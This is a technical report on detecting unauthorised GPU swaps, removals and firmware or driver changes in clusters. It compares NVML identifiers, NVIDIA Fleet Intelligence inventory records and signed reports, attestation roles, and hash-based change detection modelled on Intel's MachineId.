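# Detecting unauthorised hardware changes in GPU clusters by device identifiers and driver versions

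## How a cluster knows which GPUs it has

A GPU cluster is a group of servers that share a fast network and do most of their computing on graphics processing units (GPUs). Manufacturers first built GPUs to draw images, but data-centre models now serve mainly as accelerators, which are processors for AI and other work that splits into many parallel pieces. A GPU board can cost tens of thousands of dollars, and a large cluster holds thousands of them.

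Operators keep an inventory of which GPU is in which server, and which firmware and driver it runs. From time to time they compare the current inventory with an approved earlier one, the baseline, and investigate the differences. They do this mostly for routine purposes such as maintenance, warranty claims and software updates. The comparison is also the obvious way to notice that somebody has taken a board, swapped it for a worse one or tampered with its firmware. Whether it would reveal any of these changes depends on how the entries get into the inventory.

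### The path from GPU to program

A typical AI server has one or two ordinary processors (CPUs), which run the operating system, and several GPUs, often eight. Each GPU sits on a circuit board with two small data stores. One holds the VBIOS, the firmware that starts the GPU. The other, the InfoROM, holds the board's settings and a history of its condition, according to NVIDIA's manual for its command-line tool nvidia-smi. The board usually connects to the CPU through PCI Express, the standard link between a computer and its add-on cards.

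A monitoring program normally gets information about a GPU by calling NVML, NVIDIA's library for querying GPUs, rather than by reading the board itself. NVML passes the request to the driver, the host software that operates the GPU, and the driver gets the value and returns it through NVML. NVIDIA supplies NVML with the driver and builds its nvidia-smi tool on NVML. An inventory agent, the program on each server that sends hardware details to a central record, typically uses NVML too.

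So every reading passes through software on the host. The agent and nvidia-smi both take a GPU's serial number from NVML, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm it. Anybody with administrator rights on the server can replace the agent, the library or the driver. The driver is not hard to rebuild, because NVIDIA publishes the source code of its open kernel modules (the part of the driver that runs in the core of the operating system) and explains how to compile them. NVIDIA requires the open modules on its Grace Hopper and Blackwell data-centre platforms. Outsiders can inspect the published code, but a reading from NVML can still be no more trustworthy than the server it came from.

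Two other methods avoid some of this dependence, although a basic inventory still starts from NVML. Many servers contain a management controller, a small separate computer that can read some GPU details without the operating system. Some data-centre GPUs can also sign evidence with a key inside the chip.

The readings can also change when nobody has touched the hardware. According to *Device Queries*, a chapter of NVIDIA's NVML reference, the current function for counting GPUs includes devices that the calling program has no permission to use. The older version leaves them out, so an agent that switches to the new one can report extra GPUs in an unchanged server. GPUs can also disappear from the readings while still in the rack. NVML has separate error codes for a GPU that has "fallen off the bus" (it no longer responds) and for one with a badly attached power cable.

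### What can change, and who might change it

Someone making unauthorised changes to a cluster can swap, remove or add a GPU, rewrite the firmware on a board, or replace the driver on a server. They can also insert a device on a connection, such as the one between a GPU and the server's main board, where it could observe or alter the traffic.

Different people have reasons to make each of these changes. A dishonest technician or repair contractor might remove a board to sell it, or leave a cheaper one in the slot. A supplier might pass off used boards as new. An added GPU may be stolen or come from a source that nobody has vetted. A tenant who rents a whole machine with administrator rights may be able to change its driver or firmware, and so may an intruder who has taken over an administrator's account. Inserting a device takes physical access and much preparation, which suggests an intelligence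 service or somebody in the supply chain.

When the inventory is for an outsider, such as a customer or a government inspector, the operator may both have a motive to falsify it and run the software that produces it.

Technicians routinely swap failed GPUs and administrators routinely update drivers, so none of these acts is illegitimate in itself. Here, a change is unauthorised when no approved work order matches it. The match has to be fairly exact. For a GPU swap, the work order must give the server, the slot, and the serial numbers of the old and new boards. Detection therefore depends partly on good paperwork. If technicians close their work orders late or leave out serial numbers, the comparison will hide a theft among false alarms, and if the thief can approve work orders, it will raise no alarm at all.

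### The identifiers

Most programs tell GPUs apart by the GPU UUID (universally unique identifier). NVIDIA defines it as a globally unique and immutable value, which the driver reports as a hexadecimal string in five parts. It matches nothing printed on the board, so nobody can check it by looking at the card. NVIDIA also does not explain in its definition where the driver gets the value. The identifier is immutable on a normal system, but nothing in the string lets an operator confirm this.

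The board serial number is the identifier that a person can check by looking at the card. It is on a sticker with a bar code, on the card's rear plate near the bracket (NVIDIA, 2023). NVML returns the same number on every product that has an InfoROM, which suggests that the number is stored there, though the NVML reference does not state this explicitly. The manufacturer assigns the number once, and it should never change. If the sticker and the NVML reading differ, one of them is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone can move a sticker from one board to another. In practice, somebody also has to open the server to read the sticker.

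One serial number can also cover more than one GPU. NVIDIA has sold boards with two GPUs, and both GPUs report the board's serial number. NVIDIA therefore now discourages programs from looking up a GPU by serial number and recommends the UUID instead. A careful inventory records the UUID to identify each GPU and the serial number to identify the physical board.

A GPU's bus address, which NVIDIA calls the PCI bus ID, gives its position in the server as a domain, bus, device and function. The server assigns the address at startup. Because the address belongs to the position rather than the card, no label on the card can confirm it, and NVIDIA warns that it may change when cards are added, removed or moved. The address therefore can't identify a card, but it is useful context, because a replaced card normally appears as a new serial number at an old bus address. Programs also number GPUs from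 zero in the order the driver lists them. This number is the worst identifier to store, because NVIDIA does not guarantee the same order after a reboot. An inventory that relied on it could report that two GPUs had traded places when the server had only restarted.

A board's part number identifies its model, so identical boards share it. The manufacturer writes it into the InfoROM, and it should stay the same for the life of the board. If the part number in a slot changes, someone has installed a different model, but replacing a board with another of the same model doesn't change it. The NVML reference does not link the part number to any label, but an operator can still compare it with the purchase order.

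The VBIOS version is a short text string that names the firmware on the board. Legitimate updates change it, so any label that records it will go out of date. More importantly, altered firmware can carry an unaltered version string, because the string is not a digest of the firmware's contents.

The driver version has the same weakness, and it describes the server rather than any one GPU. It changes with every driver update. NVIDIA instructs operators who compile the kernel modules themselves to use source code of the same version as the rest of the driver, so modules built from edited code can have the same version number as NVIDIA's own. NVIDIA is also replacing the nvidia-smi field "Driver Version" with "KMD Version" (for kernel-mode driver), and does not promise that the tool's output will stay compatible between releases. An agent that reads the printed text may therefore eventually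 get a blank for the driver version.

With Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), an administrator can divide one GPU into several partitions for separate jobs. Each partition has its own UUID, which stays fixed only as long as that partition exists. An agent that lists these with the UUIDs of whole GPUs will report new devices when somebody has only changed a setting.

Some readings help to recognise a board even though they are not identifiers. NVML reports the total time a GPU has had a driver loaded, and GPUs with error-correcting memory keep a lifetime count of memory errors, which users cannot clear on NVIDIA's Ampere generation or later ones. These totals should only rise, so if the serial number is the same as last month but a lifetime total has fallen, the operator has good reason to check the label on the board.

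Suppose for a moment that nobody has altered the host software. The readings should then respond to each change roughly as follows.

| Change | UUID and serial number | Bus address | VBIOS and driver versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU swapped for one of the same model | New values | Usually the old address | VBIOS version may differ |
| GPU removed | Missing | Missing; other GPUs' addresses may shift | No change on the remaining GPUs |
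| GPU added | Additional values | Additional address; others may shift | No change on the existing GPUs |
| Firmware rewritten | Normally no change | No change | VBIOS version changes only if the new firmware has a different version string |
| Driver replaced | No change, unless the new driver reports false values | Same as for UUID and serial number | Driver version changes only if the new driver has a different version string |
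| Device inserted on a connection | No change | Often no change | No change |

The inventory is good at detecting when boards are added or removed, but poor at detecting other changes. An inserted device is the hardest to detect because none of the identifiers describes the connection. NVML reports the speed and width of the PCI Express link and how many times data was resent. An inserted device might change those figures, but so might a worn connector, and an idle GPU can lower its link speed as part of normal power saving.

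### Three separate questions

People often ask whether a GPU is "the right one" and mean three things at once.

To check whether a device is the same one as before, the operator needs a baseline record and an identifier that stays with the device. Some tools shorten the comparison by reducing the identifiers to a hash, a short digest that changes when any of them does. The comparison will never detect a counterfeit board that was already in the server when the baseline was recorded.

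Checking whether a GPU is genuine requires information from the manufacturer, because only the manufacturer can confirm what it made. The check doesn't depend on which GPU was there before, so it still passes if a thief replaces one genuine GPU with another.

Checking whether a GPU is in an approved state requires a list of acceptable firmware, drivers and settings. A genuine GPU that passes this check can later fail it after a bad update.

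*Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) separates much the same questions. It is a working draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Under the draft, whoever checks a device can give separate numerical verdicts on its individual identity, its hardware, its configuration and the programs it has loaded. The thief's replacement GPU could receive a 2 for hardware, meaning genuine, and a 97 for identity, meaning that the checker does not recognise a device it ought to recognise. The questions are not fully separated, since the hardware verdict also covers firmware. The identity verdict requires evidence signed with a private key, so a serial number read through NVML would not qualify.

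### Attester, verifier and relying party

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, RFC 9334), an earlier IETF document, provides the terms for who checks whom. It describes three main roles. An attester produces evidence about itself. A verifier compares that evidence with a policy and with expected values, and issues a result. A relying party uses the result to make a decision. In a cluster, the attester might be a server with its GPUs, the verifier a central service that holds the baseline, and the relying party the scheduler that decides whether the server may receive work. The manufacturer has two further roles. It vouches that its devices can produce sound evidence, and it supplies the expected values for its firmware.

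The framework described by Birkholz and colleagues covers this use. Their first example is a network operator who wants trustworthy reports on the identity and versions of the hardware and software on its machines, for inventories, audits and notices of anomalies. They also explain that knowing a device is genuine is not enough, because a company may want to admit only the laptops it owns, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer.

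Birkholz and colleagues divide the attester into a part that collects the evidence and a part that the evidence describes. The two must be isolated from each other, or the part under inspection could forge its own report. An ordinary GPU inventory fails this requirement because the operating system carries out the inspection and is also one of the things inspected. The driver version is the clearest example, since the driver itself supplies it. A verifier can still accept such readings by assuming that the lower layers of software are sound, which they usually will be. Birkholz and colleagues regard the assurance as stronger when hardware, or code in read-only memory, attests to the information.

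Even if all eight GPUs in a server produced sound evidence about themselves, the statement that they are installed together in that server would still come from the server. Birkholz and colleagues discuss similar arrangements, which they call composite devices. In their example of a large router, every slot produces its own evidence, and one main slot collects it, adds a description of the layout and sends everything to the verifier.

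How much this matters depends on who fills the roles. A company that owns its cluster is attester, verifier and relying party at once, and mainly has to fear accidents, thieves and intruders. A customer who rents GPUs, or a government that wants to know where they are, is a relying party outside the company and needs evidence the company could not simply have made up.

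## NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence: the record an inventory agent keeps

Fleet Intelligence is a cloud service for monitoring NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs. NVIDIA announced it in December 2025 as optional software that customers install themselves, and made it generally available for free in May 2026. An inventory agent on each server sends readings to NVIDIA's cloud, which customers view on a web dashboard.

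NVIDIA promotes the service mainly as a way to get more work out of GPUs by finding overheating, faulty parts and idle capacity. The agent also sends the serial number of every GPU it finds, together with the firmware and driver versions, so a customer who installs it to monitor temperatures gets a hardware inventory too.

### Enrolling a server

An administrator first adds a node, NVIDIA's word for one server, on the dashboard. A wizard gives instructions for installing the agent as a Linux package or through Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many servers. The administrator then creates an enrolment token, a secret string that lets a server join the customer's account, and chooses how long it stays valid. The dashboard displays the token only once, but the administrator can use it for other servers until it expires, according to NVIDIA's *Inventory* guide.

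The administrator next runs an enrolment command on the server. According to NVIDIA's *Usage* guide, the agent first checks that the server has a supported GPU (Ampere or later), a recent enough driver and the required monitoring software. If a check fails, enrolment stops unless the administrator overrides the check. The agent then sends the token to NVIDIA over an encrypted connection and receives a second credential, which it stores on the server and uses for all later reports. The server should appear on the dashboard within one to five minutes.

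The administrator can also give the server a "compute zone", a location such as a particular data centre. Since version 1.4.2, this label has come from the agent, and customers can no longer assign it on the dashboard. Because the administrator types in the label, it is not evidence of where the server is.

Enrolment links a server to a customer's account but does not verify which server it is. No enrolment step uses a key held in the hardware, and the same token works on any suitable machine. The first inventory becomes the baseline by default, so the operator should compare it with the delivery papers.

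### From the GPU to the dashboard

NVIDIA assembled the agent largely from existing software. DCGM (Data Center GPU Manager), NVIDIA's own monitoring tool for data-centre GPUs, supplies the temperatures, clock speeds, error counts and similar measurements. NVIDIA (2026) built the agent on GPUd, an open-source program that monitors a GPU server. GPUd's code also collects the description of the machine, including the GPU identifiers.

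NVIDIA's *Architecture* guide explains that measurements pass from the GPU to the driver, then through NVML and DCGM to the agent. For identifiers, the function that describes the machine queries NVML directly, according to *machineinfo* (2026), NVIDIA's documentation for the agent's source code. The function can then replace NVML's GPU numbering with DCGM's, so that "GPU 3" means the same device in the inventory and in the temperature charts. Both routes go through the driver, so DCGM doesn't provide an independent check on a serial number.

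By default, the agent sends health data every minute and runs its inventory once an hour. Customers can shorten the inventory interval to five minutes, according to NVIDIA's *Configuration* guide. At the default interval, a new board could be in use for most of an hour before its serial number reaches the dashboard.

The agent keeps metrics and events on the server for 24 hours. NVIDIA's cloud keeps data for 365 days unless the customer chooses another period, according to NVIDIA's *Settings* guide. That is long enough for maintenance, but an auditor who asks about a swap from eighteen months ago may find that the record of the original hardware has been deleted.

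An administrator can also switch off the inventory and leave the health data running. The server then still appears active on the dashboard, but its hardware details stop updating. The "last seen" time would not reveal this, because it shows when the agent last checked in. NVIDIA introduced that label in version 1.5 because the old one, "last updated", suggested that the data had changed.

### Which fields describe the hardware

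Customers can view a server's details on the dashboard or fetch them through an API, which NVIDIA documents in *Get detailed node information*. The table below lists the fields most useful for detecting a hardware change. The reasons for collecting them come from NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale*, which has no entry for the boot ID or the chassis serial number.

| Field | What it belongs to | Why NVIDIA collects it |
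|---|---|---|
| Node UUID | The service's entry for the server | To identify each server that has GPUs |
| Machine ID | A file in the operating system | To give the machine a stable identity for tracking assets |
| Boot ID | The current run of the operating system | NVIDIA gives no reason |
| GPU UUID | One GPU | To match measurements to the right GPU and follow its health |
| Serial number | One GPU board | For warranties, returns and inventories |
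| Chassis serial number | The enclosure that holds the GPU | NVIDIA gives no reason |
| Bus ID | The GPU's position in the server | To map the server's layout and diagnose connection errors |
| VBIOS version | The firmware on the GPU board | To find firmware with known problems or missing updates |
| Driver version | The software on the server | To find drivers that don't match or cause failures |

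None of these reasons is about theft or tampering. The fields can still help detect either, but this explains why some are a poor fit.

The machine ID is the easiest identifier to misread because it belongs to the operating system installation rather than the server hardware. GPUd reads it from a text file that Linux normally creates during installation or first boot. The ID therefore changes if a technician reinstalls the operating system and keeps the same eight GPUs, but not if a thief replaces all eight and leaves the disk alone. Administrators who copy one disk image to many servers can also give them all the same machine ID by mistake. NVIDIA nevertheless requires it. Version 1.9 fixed a fault in which enrolment through Kubernetes failed because the agent could not read the file.

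The agent also records a system UUID, which identifies the server more reliably. On a physical machine, the UUID comes from the motherboard's firmware and normally survives an operating system reinstall. On a virtual machine, the virtualisation software supplies it, so it identifies the virtual machine rather than the physical server.

Linux generates a new random boot ID every time the server starts. The ID contains no information about the hardware, but if two inventories of a server have different boot IDs, the server must have restarted between them. The agent also sends the time of the latest start, which NVIDIA uses to calculate uptime and to spot servers that restart too often.

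The chassis serial number is a hardware value, although the agent gets it through NVML too. NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2026) defines it as the serial number of the chassis that contains the GPU. NVML can also return the GPU's slot within the chassis. If a GPU's own serial number stays the same but its chassis serial number changes, somebody has probably moved the GPU to another chassis.

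### One GPU replaced

Suppose a server has eight GPUs of the same model, and a technician replaces the fifth one on 14 May. With made-up values, and assuming that the host reports honestly, the record would change like this:

| Field | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPU count | 8 | 8 |
| Fifth GPU: UUID | GPU-5e07… | GPU-c1b4… |
| Fifth GPU: serial number | …0415 | …0922 |
| Fifth GPU: bus ID | 0000:9b:00.0 | 0000:9b:00.0 |
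| Fifth GPU: VBIOS version | Same as the other seven | Possibly different |
| Other seven GPUs: UUIDs and serial numbers | Seven values | The same seven values |
| Chassis serial number | …7730 | …7730 |
| Node UUID, machine ID and system UUID | Three values | The same three values |
| Driver version | 580.95 | 580.95 |
| Boot ID | 41d2… | 9fa8… |
| Latest start | 2 March, 06:10 | 14 May, 11:36 |

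The new serial number at the old bus address means the GPU was replaced. An operator who tracked only the GPU count or only the machine ID would miss the change.

The restart helps to date the change. Technicians normally shut a server down before removing a GPU, so the agent's check-ins should stop. If the check-ins stopped at 10:02 and resumed at 11:38, the swap probably took place in between, and the operator can look for a matching work order from that period.

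A restart makes a replacement more plausible but doesn't confirm it, because servers restart for many reasons. The boot ID and start time come from the same operating system as the serial numbers, so anyone who could falsify one could falsify the others. The gap in check-ins is slightly better evidence because NVIDIA's service observes it from outside the server, but a network fault can also cause a gap.

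DCGM's measurements may also help. They include the lifetime count of memory errors and the number of memory rows the GPU has "remapped", meaning faulty rows it has replaced with spares. If the old GPU had twelve remapped rows and the one in its place has none, that is consistent with a different board. A driver restart alone should not erase this history, but it does reset DCGM's energy total, so a low total only confirms that the driver restarted.

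A replacement GPU from a later production batch may have newer firmware than its neighbours. Customers can sort the service's list of servers by GPU firmware, which puts servers whose GPUs have different VBIOS versions at the top, according to NVIDIA's *Get nodes overview and states*. This won't catch a replacement that has the same version as the other GPUs.

If the serial number changes but the boot ID doesn't, the operator should first suspect that the reading is wrong. According to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes, the service listed duplicate serial numbers for GPUs in GB200 systems, which combine NVIDIA CPUs with Blackwell GPUs, before version 1.3. A customer who compared inventories from before and after the correction could have seen serial numbers change in servers that nobody had opened. The record also contains the agent's version, so the operator can check whether an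 update coincided with the change.

The service may not flag any of this. NVIDIA describes alerts for faults, lost contact, firmware versions, security flaws and the like. An operator who wants to be alerted to a changed serial number will probably need a separate program to compare the inventories.

### One GPU missing

If the fifth GPU disappears and nothing replaces it, the GPU count falls to seven, and the record no longer has that GPU's UUID, serial number and bus address. The other seven GPUs keep their UUIDs and serial numbers, although their bus addresses may shift. Customers can filter the list of servers by GPU count, so a server with seven GPUs is easy to find in a fleet where all the others have eight.

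Before version 1.4, the agent failed to send its first description of a server if NVML could not see one of the GPUs. It now sends the details of the GPUs that NVML can see. This is more useful, but a GPU that has stopped responding now produces much the same record as an absent one.

Error messages can help distinguish a failed GPU from one that has been removed. NVIDIA's driver logs serious faults under numbers called XIDs, and Fleet Intelligence groups related ones into bursts, using categories such as "Off the Bus". If a GPU disappeared in the middle of a job, after such a burst and without a restart, it is almost certainly still in its slot. If it had no errors and was missing after a ninety-minute gap and a restart, someone may well have taken it out. If all eight GPUs disappear at once, a driver problem is more likely than theft. Since version 1.2, NVIDIA has designed the agent to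 detect GPUs even when the driver is absent and to report the problem as a driver fault.

The operator can also search the rest of the fleet for the missing serial number. If it turns up in another server, somebody has moved the board, and the operator has to find out whether they had permission. If it doesn't turn up, the board could be in a storeroom, on its way back to the manufacturer, in a server without the agent, or stolen, and somebody has to look for it in person.

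### A server that stops reporting

When a whole server stops reporting, the service marks its agent as offline. A customer may still be able to read the eight serial numbers in the last inventory, but the agent has not confirmed them since its last contact.

Since version 1.7, the "last seen" time has been the latest check-in for an online server and, for an offline server, the time when the service first detected that it had stopped checking in. It therefore gives only an approximate start for the gap.

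Reports may stop because the server lost power or its network connection, the agent crashed, or an administrator stopped the agent or removed the server from the service. NVIDIA provides a command for removing a server, intended for retiring a machine among other uses, which deletes the stored credentials and ends the reports. Reports also stop in the same way if a thief unplugs the server.

If the server comes back, the operator should check the boot ID first. If it is unchanged, the operating system kept running during the gap, so the likely cause was the network or the agent. A GPU swap is unlikely in that case, because hardly anyone would try to replace a GPU in a running server. If the boot ID is new, the server restarted, and the operator should compare all eight serial numbers with the last inventory before the gap.

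Customers can have the service automatically remove servers that stay offline for a set time, but this option is off by default. When it is on, the service keeps an audit trail of the servers it removes. The inventory report still lists removed servers with their removal dates, including those deleted by hand, so an administrator who deleted an entry to hide a missing server would leave a trace.

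### The inventory report

The inventory report lists a customer's servers in a form suitable for a spreadsheet or another program. According to NVIDIA's *Get inventory report*, each entry can include the GPU count, the UUIDs and serial numbers, the driver and firmware versions, the system UUID, and the dates of enrolment and removal. Re-enrolling a server does not change its enrolment date.

The report has no bus addresses or chassis serial numbers. In the example of the replaced GPU, an operator could see that …0415 had left the server and …0922 had arrived, but not that they had occupied the same position. The operator would need the server's detailed record to see that.

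Customers can limit the report to servers that were active during a chosen period, but this doesn't restore the serial numbers those servers had then. An operator who wants a dependable baseline should save a dated copy of the report where the people who maintain the servers can't edit it.

NVIDIA can also sign the report. The customer then receives a file with the inventory and a digital signature that covers the whole contents and the creation time. Anybody can check the signature with NVIDIA's public key and a free program called cosign. A valid signature proves that NVIDIA's service produced the file and that nobody has altered it since. NVIDIA's *Reports* guide recommends signed reports for regulatory compliance, audits and supply chain checks.

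A customer could edit an ordinary spreadsheet before handing it to an outsider. NVIDIA's signature lets the outsider check that the report hasn't been changed, but it covers only the readings NVIDIA received. If the server sent a false serial number, the signed report will contain it too.

Customers can also limit a report to particular locations, groups or tags. A genuine signed report may therefore cover only some of the servers, so an auditor has to know how many to expect. A genuine report can also fail the signature check if it was signed with an earlier key, because NVIDIA publishes only its latest one. NVIDIA expects to change keys rarely, and advises anyone with a failed check to ask the customer for a fresh copy first.

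In a later revision of NVIDIA's *Get inventory report*, customers can choose between the agent's inventory and one that NVIDIA gathers out-of-band, through the management controllers.

### What the agent can't guarantee

When it announced the service, NVIDIA stressed that the agent only reads information and cannot change a GPU's settings or operation. It also said that its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. NVIDIA has published the agent's source code so that customers can inspect it. Customers can also have the agent write its output to local files to see what it collects.

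These measures protect customers who might worry about what NVIDIA's software does on their servers, but they do little for somebody who doubts the customer. The licence lets anyone modify the agent, and publishing the code doesn't prove that a given server runs the published version. For the fields in the table above, the service still relies on the host to report honestly. That is a reasonable assumption when a company is checking its own cluster for stolen boards, but not when the company has something to hide. The service's daily check of evidence signed inside the GPU is a separate matter.

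The service also covers only enrolled servers. If a company owns 1,000 servers and enrols 900, the dashboard can be accurate about those 900 and show nothing about the other 100. A GPU moved from an enrolled server to an unenrolled one disappears from the dashboard.

For its first months the service was voluntary for everyone, so such gaps concerned only the customer. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence as a measure against smuggling (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Some of the companies running the agent will then be ones that NVIDIA wants to check on. To notice servers that such a company has left out, NVIDIA would need a separate list of what the company owns, such as NVIDIA's own sales records.

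## Intel's edge agent: detecting change by hashing identifiers

Fleet Intelligence collects serial numbers but largely leaves the customer to compare them. One way to automate the comparison is to combine a server's identifiers into a single hash and check whether it changes. Intel does this in the Reporting Agent for its Open Edge Platform, software for running servers outside large data centres, such as those in shops and factories. The agent doesn't cover GPUs, but the method is easy to extend to them.

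### Intel's MachineId

The agent uses SHA-256, a standard function that turns text of any length into a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Cryptographers designed it so that nobody can calculate the text from its hash or find two texts with the same hash.

Intel's *Edge Node Reporting Agent* describes an agent that reads the system UUID, the system serial number and the MAC address of every network card (a hardware address that identifies the card on a local network). The agent sorts the MAC addresses, joins all the values into one string and hashes it to produce the MachineId, which it computes again at each collection. It also saves the first MachineId in a file on the server and reports it as the InitialMachineId. If the two values differ, some of the hardware has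 changed since the first collection.

Intel needs both values because a server's name should stay the same when a technician replaces a part, while a change detector must respond to the replacement. The saved value lets an administrator find the same server in the records after its MachineId has changed. NVIDIA's Infra Controller, a program for managing GPU servers, also creates machine IDs by hashing. NVIDIA's *Endpoints Reference* lists only the system's serial number and manufacturer as inputs, so installing a new network card should not change that ID.

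A changed MachineId doesn't show which part changed, because replacing either the motherboard or a network card produces a new 64-digit hash. After one legitimate repair, the current value will permanently differ from the initial one, so an operator has to compare each report with the previous one to notice the next change. The hash may also change on some servers when the hardware has not, because the command Intel gives for reading MAC addresses doesn't filter out virtual network interfaces, which software creates and deletes.

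The agent sends a full description of the system after every restart and hourly reports that cover only applications. This schedule is reasonable for parts that technicians replace with the power off.

The inputs to the MachineId hash do not include GPUs, so somebody could replace every GPU in the server without changing the MachineId. The agent's hardware description covers processors, memory and disks, but not GPUs. Intel's *Edge Node Hardware Discovery Agent* describes a separate program that reports GPUs, but it saves nothing on the server and rediscovers the hardware after each restart. The central system would therefore have to compare the current GPUs with those reported earlier.

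### Building a GPU version

To apply the method to GPUs, the operator first chooses which values to hash, which determines what counts as a change. The GPU UUID and board serial number are the obvious choices because both should stay with the board. If the driver version were included, one routine update would change every hash in the cluster, so it is better to record it separately.

Including both identifiers helps when one is missing or shared. In *Nvidia gpu serial numbers*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, one user found that published nvidia-smi output always listed the serial number of GeForce boards, NVIDIA's consumer line, as "N/A". If the serial number were the only input, all of those boards would have the same hash. Data-centre GPUs can share serial numbers. A GB200 node has four GPUs but only two serial numbers, according to Ecosyste.ms' *GPU and Chassis Serial Number Exporter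 (gpuid)*, an index entry for an open-source program that records GPU serial numbers.

The inputs then need a fixed order. NVIDIA's driver can list GPUs in a different order after a restart, so the program should sort them, for example by UUID. NVIDIA had a similar problem with disks in its Infra Controller. The software recorded each disk's location together with a name that Linux assigns in the order it finds the disks. Identical machines therefore got different descriptions, and NVIDIA had to remove the name, according to its *SKU Validation*.

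The format must also stay the same. Serial numbers in NVIDIA's guide have 13 digits, such as 0002622210000. A program that treated this as an ordinary number would drop the three leading zeros and produce a different hash. A stray space would also change the hash. The values need a separator, because without one, "12" followed by "3" gives the same text as "1" followed by "23". For the fifth GPU in the earlier example, the text might be "v1;GPU-5e07…;…0415", where "v1" is the version of the format. If the program can't read a value, it should report an error, because hashing a blank instead would make a driver crash look like the theft of eight GPUs.

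The program hashes the text and stores the result as the baseline, with the date and the format version. It records the version because somebody will eventually want to add an input, which changes every hash. NVIDIA similarly keeps a version number with its hardware definitions so that a software update doesn't change how it checks existing machines.

Intel's InitialMachineId is a poor model for storing the baseline because it is kept in a file on the server itself, where an administrator could replace it. However, copies in earlier reports would still contain the original value.

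At every later collection, the program repeats the same steps and compares the new hash with the baseline.

### One hash per node or one per GPU

For the same eight-GPU server, the operator can sort all eight pairs of identifiers by UUID, join them and hash the result to get one value for the node. They can also hash each GPU separately and store each hash next to the GPU's bus address. The table shows how both designs, and Intel's MachineId, respond to three changes. The values are made up, and each column after the baseline shows one change on its own.

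| Hash | Baseline | Fifth GPU replaced | Second and fifth GPUs trade slots | Network card replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU in second slot | 3f1a… | 3f1a… | c802… | 3f1a… |
| GPU in fifth slot | c802… | 76be… | 3f1a… | c802… |
| GPUs in the other six slots | Six values | Same six values | Same six values | Same six values |
| All eight GPUs together | b7e0… | 4d19… | b7e0… | b7e0… |
| Intel's MachineId | 91cc… | 91cc… | 91cc… | 2ea6… |

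When a technician replaces the fifth GPU, the node hash changes but doesn't show which of the eight boards is new. The separate hashes do show this, and the operator can search the cluster for c802… as they would for a missing serial number.

When two GPUs are swapped between slots, the node hash stays the same, because sorting by UUID puts the same eight pairs in the same order. This is fine for detecting theft, since all eight boards are still there, but it matters more for repairs. Technicians sometimes swap two boards to find out whether a fault follows the board or stays with the slot, and an operator who doesn't know about the swap could later remove the wrong board.

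The operator could make the node hash sensitive to position by including the bus addresses. But adding an unrelated card can shift those addresses, which would change the hash even though no GPU had moved. Including the address in each GPU's own hash is worse, because moving a board would change its hash and nobody could recognise it by the old one. Storing the address beside the hash makes more sense.

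Saving space is a poor reason to prefer the node hash, because a SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes and storing one for each GPU in an 8,000-GPU cluster takes about 256 kilobytes. An operator who can safely keep the serial numbers may not need hashes, since a program can compare serial numbers just as easily and the result is easier to understand. Hashes are more useful when the operator wants to share a record without revealing the identifiers.

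Some operators use NVIDIA's Infra Controller, which makes a much coarser comparison. It can check a server against a definition of its expected hardware when the server first joins and after each tenant leaves. For GPUs, it compares the model, memory capacity and number installed, so it does not detect a thief replacing a board with another of the same model. If the thief leaves a cheaper model instead, the check fails and, in the standard mode, the controller stops assigning the server to tenants.

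### False inputs and guessable serial numbers

If somebody replaces a GPU but the server still reports the old serial number and UUID, the program will compute the old hash and miss the replacement, because hashing doesn't check whether the identifiers are true. The hash also stays the same when a change inside a GPU doesn't affect its identifiers, as in some memory repairs.

A plain hash is also a poor way to keep a serial number secret. Although SHA-256 can't be reversed, anyone can hash every possible serial number until one of the results matches. Thirteen digits allow only ten trillion possibilities, few enough for a modern GPU to try them all.

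The password-security company Specops compared how fast several GPUs compute hashes. In Specops' *Do AI GPUs Make Password Cracking Faster?*, the RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card, managed 27.7 billion SHA-256 hashes per second. NVIDIA's H200, a data-centre GPU, managed 15.1 billion. The time to try every serial number on the RTX 5090 is therefore

10¹³ ÷ (27.7 × 10⁹ per second) ≈ 361 seconds,

or about six minutes. The H200 would need about eleven. On average, the search would find a particular number in half that time, and the same run could recover the serial numbers of a whole cluster, because the program can compare each guess with a long list of hashes.

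Real serial numbers are even easier to guess because they are not random. In the example that Ecosyste.ms gives for an H100 server, all eight serial numbers begin with 165. Anyone who guessed those three digits would have ten billion possibilities left, which the RTX 5090 could try in under half a second.

Adding the UUID to the input makes guessing much harder. The UUID has 32 hexadecimal digits, so there could be around 10³⁸ values if NVIDIA doesn't assign them in a predictable pattern. Intel's MachineId gets some protection from its system UUID in the same way. The protection disappears if the attacker already has the UUIDs, for example from an old inventory.

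Another option is a deliberately slow hash function such as bcrypt, which many websites use for passwords. Specops lists about 305,000 bcrypt hashes per second for the RTX 5090. At that rate, the search would take roughly 380 days on one card and about four days on a hundred.

A keyed hash is a better solution. The operator generates a long, secret random key and hashes it together with the serial number, usually through a standard method called HMAC. An outsider now needs the key to try every serial number, and a 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. Anyone with the key can still do the six-minute search, so the operator should keep the key on the central system and not on every server.

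Hashing an identifier with a key protects it from guessing only if the key is secret. pkg.go.dev's *machine* (2023), the documentation for a small software library, describes a function that hashes a machine's ID with a fixed key for each application. Different keys prevent two applications from matching their records directly, but if the key is readable in a published program, anyone can use it to hash guessed IDs and compare the results with the stored hash.

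An auditor who reads a serial number from a label can't check it against a record of keyed hashes without the key, and the operator can't reveal the key without exposing every other serial number. The operator can avoid this by using a separate random key for each board. If the auditor chooses ten boards to inspect, the operator reveals only those ten keys. The auditor then computes the ten hashes from the labels and compares them with the record the operator handed over earlier. For this check, the hash can't include the UUID, which isn't on the label, unless the operator reveals that too.

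### Protecting old entries

All of these comparisons depend on nobody altering the old records. A thief who can edit the baseline can put the replacement board's hash there, so that the server appears unchanged.

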